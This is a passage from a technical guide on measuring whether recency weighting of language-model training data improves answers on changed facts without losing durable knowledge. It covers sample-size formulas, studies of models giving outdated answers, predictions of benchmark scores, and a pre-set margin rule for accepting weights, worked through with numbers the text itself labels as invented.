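Small losses take a surprisingly large number of questions to detect. Suppose the unweighted model answers 70% of durable questions correctly and the weighted one 69%. If each model answers its own random sample of questions, the number needed per model is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and d is the difference between them. The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a 5% two-sided risk of a false alarm. With accuracies of 0.70 and 0.69, n is about 33,000.

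Asking both models the same questions reduces this number. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, says nothing about which model is better. Only the questions that exactly one model gets right matter. If u is their share of the total, the number needed is roughly

n = 7.85 × u / d²

Two versions of the same model usually agree on most questions. If u, the share of questions that only one version answers correctly, is 10%, about 7,900 questions are enough. If the models' successes were unrelated, u would be 42% and pairing would not reduce the number of questions needed. Lucky guesses also raise u, so true-or-false questions are a poor choice for this test.

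By the same formula, a monthly *TemporalWiki* set of about 1,800 changed facts could reliably detect a difference of about 2 points when u is 10%. That is enough to detect a large gain on changed facts but not a small loss on durable ones, so the durable set usually needs to be much bigger.

Related questions provide less information than independent ones. Phan and Nguyen (*ViAdminShift*, 2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 reform of its provinces. Many of their questions were about places that had moved together from one province to another. They estimated that this roughly doubled the number of questions needed, and that their sets of 80 could detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Because the 80 questions covered just 24 old provinces, a model that made no errors of a certain kind on them could still have a true rate of such errors as high as 14%. A developer with hundreds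 of questions about one software release would have the same problem.

### When a model knows the new answer but gives the old one

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the new fact. For *Set the Clock* (2024), Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues collected 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. The largest Llama 2 model's answers best matched those for 2019, although its training data ran to September 2022.

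The model's F1 score was 17.2 out of 100 when measured against the correct answers for 2022. Adding "as of year 2022" to the question, along with five examples that had 2022 answers, raised it to 27.4. Fine-tuning the model on 5,000 other questions with 2022 answers raised it to 27.9 without a date in the prompt. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, so most of the improvement probably came from knowledge the model already had. Zhao and colleagues found that the gain was larger for popular subjects.

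Much newer models have the same problem. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, which put thousands of places in a new province. Of the 67 models that Phan and Nguyen tested, at least 20 had knowledge of the reform, meaning they gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a month and year to the question raised that share to 100% for some models.

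The position of the date mattered too. With reasoning turned off and today's date in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question itself, 7 of 8 models never gave only the old province. Each comparison used only 80 questions, but the differences are large.

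*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* suggests a possible reason. Its prompts changed the year a model stated as the current one in 94.6% of trials, but changed the year implied by the model's choice between past and present tense in only 1.7%. A model can therefore state the right date without answering as if it were that date.

It is unclear how common the problem is for ordinary facts. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, the models gave the old office-holder by default in only 4–10% of the cases where they could produce the new one. Many of the new office-holders had taken over years before the models' training ended, so people had written a good deal about them. The Vietnamese reform was recent, and many of the questions named a district that no longer exists, which may have made the old answer more likely.

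To test recency weighting, the developer should ask the model about each changed fact twice, once without a date and once with one. If weighting improves only the answers to questions without a date, it has mostly changed which answer the model gives by default, and adding a date to the prompt might achieve the same thing without retraining. If it also improves the answers to questions with a date, the model has probably learned more new facts. The developer should count outdated answers separately from other errors, because they look plausible and users have no warning that they are wrong.

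The durable questions need the same dates, since a date can also cause errors. In Phan and Nguyen's test, including a date led two models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, to assign places that had not changed province to a neighbouring one, which lowered their accuracy on those places by 18–21 points.

The question should give the date but not mention the change. Three models that did not know about the reform never named the new province when asked plainly. They named it 1–8% of the time when the question gave only a date, and 19–43% of the time when it mentioned the reform, probably by guessing a neighbouring province.

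### Why recent scores are a better guide

Test results also go out of date. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, on 12 datasets with dated examples. The tasks included answering medical questions, classifying patents and matching legal citations. They used each model's scores on earlier examples to predict its score on the next year's or month's examples. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

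| Prediction based on | Error for the next year | Error for the next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest score only | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Average with exponentially decaying weights | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2, a forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Using only the latest year's score cut the error by about a third compared with averaging every year. For monthly scores, an average with exponentially decaying weights did better than the latest score alone, probably because a single month's score is noisier. The decay function used to weight training documents can therefore help weight test scores too.

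Averaging old and new scores can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. In one dataset, models classify arXiv papers by subject from their titles. A developer using the average of all earlier years would have chosen Llama 3.1 70B in each of 11 years, but Qwen3 32B with reasoning was better in 10 of them. Llama's lead on older papers kept its average higher long after Qwen had overtaken it on new ones. This was the worst failure of this kind that Thomas and colleagues found. Across all the datasets, using only the latest year's scores roughly halved the number of choices that lowered accuracy by more than two points.

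The latest month's score predicted the next month's score better than the average of all earlier scores did, but it was worse at predicting which model would come first. Much of the improvement came from correcting errors that all the models shared, such as those caused by unusually hard questions in a given month, and correcting these doesn't change the ranking. A developer comparing half-lives should therefore use at least a year of recent questions, or a decaying average of monthly scores.

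### A rule for accepting the weights

A developer can choose the weights by testing on recent data from the target domain, then accept them only if performance on durable knowledge drops by no more than a limit set in advance.

If M is the largest acceptable loss, the second part of the rule requires that

lower end of the 95% interval for (weighted accuracy − unweighted accuracy) > −M

This rule is stricter than requiring no significant loss, because a test that is too small fails it. A one-point loss would hardly ever be significant on a test with 100 questions, so almost any weighting would pass the looser requirement.

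The developer has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because it is tempting to decide afterwards that a loss is acceptable. Phan and Nguyen set several limits in advance, including one of 10 points for how much a prompt could affect answers about unchanged places. They compared their estimates with that limit without allowing for random error, so, as they note, results close to it are uncertain. Comparing the end of the interval with the limit, instead of the estimate, avoids this problem.

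The following example uses invented numbers. A developer is choosing a half-life for software documentation and sets M at 1 point. The unweighted model correctly answers 52% of 4,000 questions about changed facts and 70% of 10,000 durable questions. "Lost" is the number of durable questions that only the unweighted model gets right, and "gained" is the number that only the weighted model gets right.

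| Half-life | Gain on changed facts, points | Durable: lost | Durable: gained | Durable: change in points (95% interval) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | +9.0 | 900 | 700 | −2.0 (−2.8 to −1.2) | Reject |
| 2 years | +7.5 | 560 | 500 | −0.6 (−1.2 to 0.0) | Reject |
| 4 years | +5.0 | 420 | 400 | −0.2 (−0.8 to +0.4) | Accept |

For n questions, the interval is the measured change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where

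standard error = √(lost + gained − (lost − gained)²/n) / n

For the four-year half-life, this is √(820 − 0.04)/10,000, or 0.29 points.

The one-year half-life gives the largest gain on changed facts but clearly loses too much on durable questions. The two-year half-life's loss on durable questions is not statistically significant, but the true loss could exceed the one-point margin, so it fails. If the same pattern continued, it would take about 26,000 durable questions to show that the loss was within the margin. The four-year half-life passes and still gives a five-point gain on changed facts. Testing three candidates raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck, so the developer should confirm the result on a fresh set of durable questions.

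The four-year half-life could still be harming rare knowledge. Suppose 2,000 of the durable questions are about facts that appear on only a few old pages, and the weighted model loses 120 correct answers on these questions and gains 92. Its accuracy on them falls by 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.8 to 0.0. If the developer had set a separate margin of 2 points for rare facts, the four-year half-life would fail because the interval includes losses larger than 2 points. The developer would then add a floor and rerun the test.
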